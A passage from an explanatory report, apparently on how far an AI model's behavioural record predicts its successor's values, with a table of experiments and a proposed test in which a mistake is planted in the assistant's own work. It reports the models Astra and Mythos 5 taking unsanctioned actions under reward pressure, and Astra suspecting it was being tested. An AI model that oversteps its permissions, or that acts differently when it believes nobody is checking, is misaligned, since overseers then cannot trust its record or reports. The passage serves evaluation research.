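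Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one part of the comparison at a time:

| Possible reason for the change | What to vary | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Count attempts as well as completed actions, or give Sol a tool that does the difficult part | If Sol now matches Astra, the models differ in ability |
| Test conditions | Run both models with the same limits stated and unstated, and in more and less realistic settings | If the order of the two models reverses, neither rate describes the model in general |
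| Different values | Compare attempts when both models have the same ability, instructions and beliefs about whether the setting is real | A gap that remains is probably a difference in values |

The last comparison is the hardest, because researchers can't directly control whether a model believes it is being tested. They can make the setting more realistic, but a more capable successor is likely to be better at noticing unrealistic details.

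### How far the record carries over

There is a reasonable case that one model's values predict its successor's. Developers reuse data, methods and principles. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, models that shared only training text became similarly neutral. Two Claude models of different sizes behaved much alike when they could edit their own prompts. Finished assistants changed little when Arora and colleagues trained them further without also prompting them. Astra also improved on tests that its developers hadn't yet written when they were training it.

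Predictions can also rest on pressures that models share. Astra took unsanctioned actions, and in October 2026 AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned action of the same kind. The two models share no weights and their developers follow different written principles, but both were trained on difficult tasks where reward depends on success. A failure in one company's model may therefore be better evidence about a rival's next model than a good record is, because the same pressure is likely to act on both.

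One argument against predicting a successor's values from its predecessor's is that good behaviour fits more than one set of values, as the 95 honest replies did. A developer who corrects the visible exceptions improves the model but also removes some of the evidence about what lies behind its behaviour. Narrow training can have wide effects, so a small change to the data may matter more than all the data the developer kept. Developers also can't simply extend a trend across models of different sizes, because the experiments on context found no clear relation between capability and how far a task changes a model's choices.

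New abilities create situations that a predecessor's record doesn't cover, however long that record is. An assistant that only answers questions never has to decide whether to report a mistake in a week of its own work, and testing a model that can't break into a protected system reveals little about whether it would if it could. The record is most useful for a successor that does the same work more accurately, and least useful for one that works alone for days in settings that nobody can fully check.

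Developers can still collect more informative evidence before they build the successor. They could plant a mistake in the old assistant's own work, let it find the mistake, and give it good reason to think that nobody else will look. An assistant with a patchwork of values, in which honesty governs its reports, would mention the mistake, while one that says what graders approve would not. The developers would have to keep this case out of all later training so that they could give the successor the same test. The test would stop being informative if a model guessed that someone was looking, and Astra voiced that kind of suspicion in its reasoning in about half of Apollo's samples at its highest setting.
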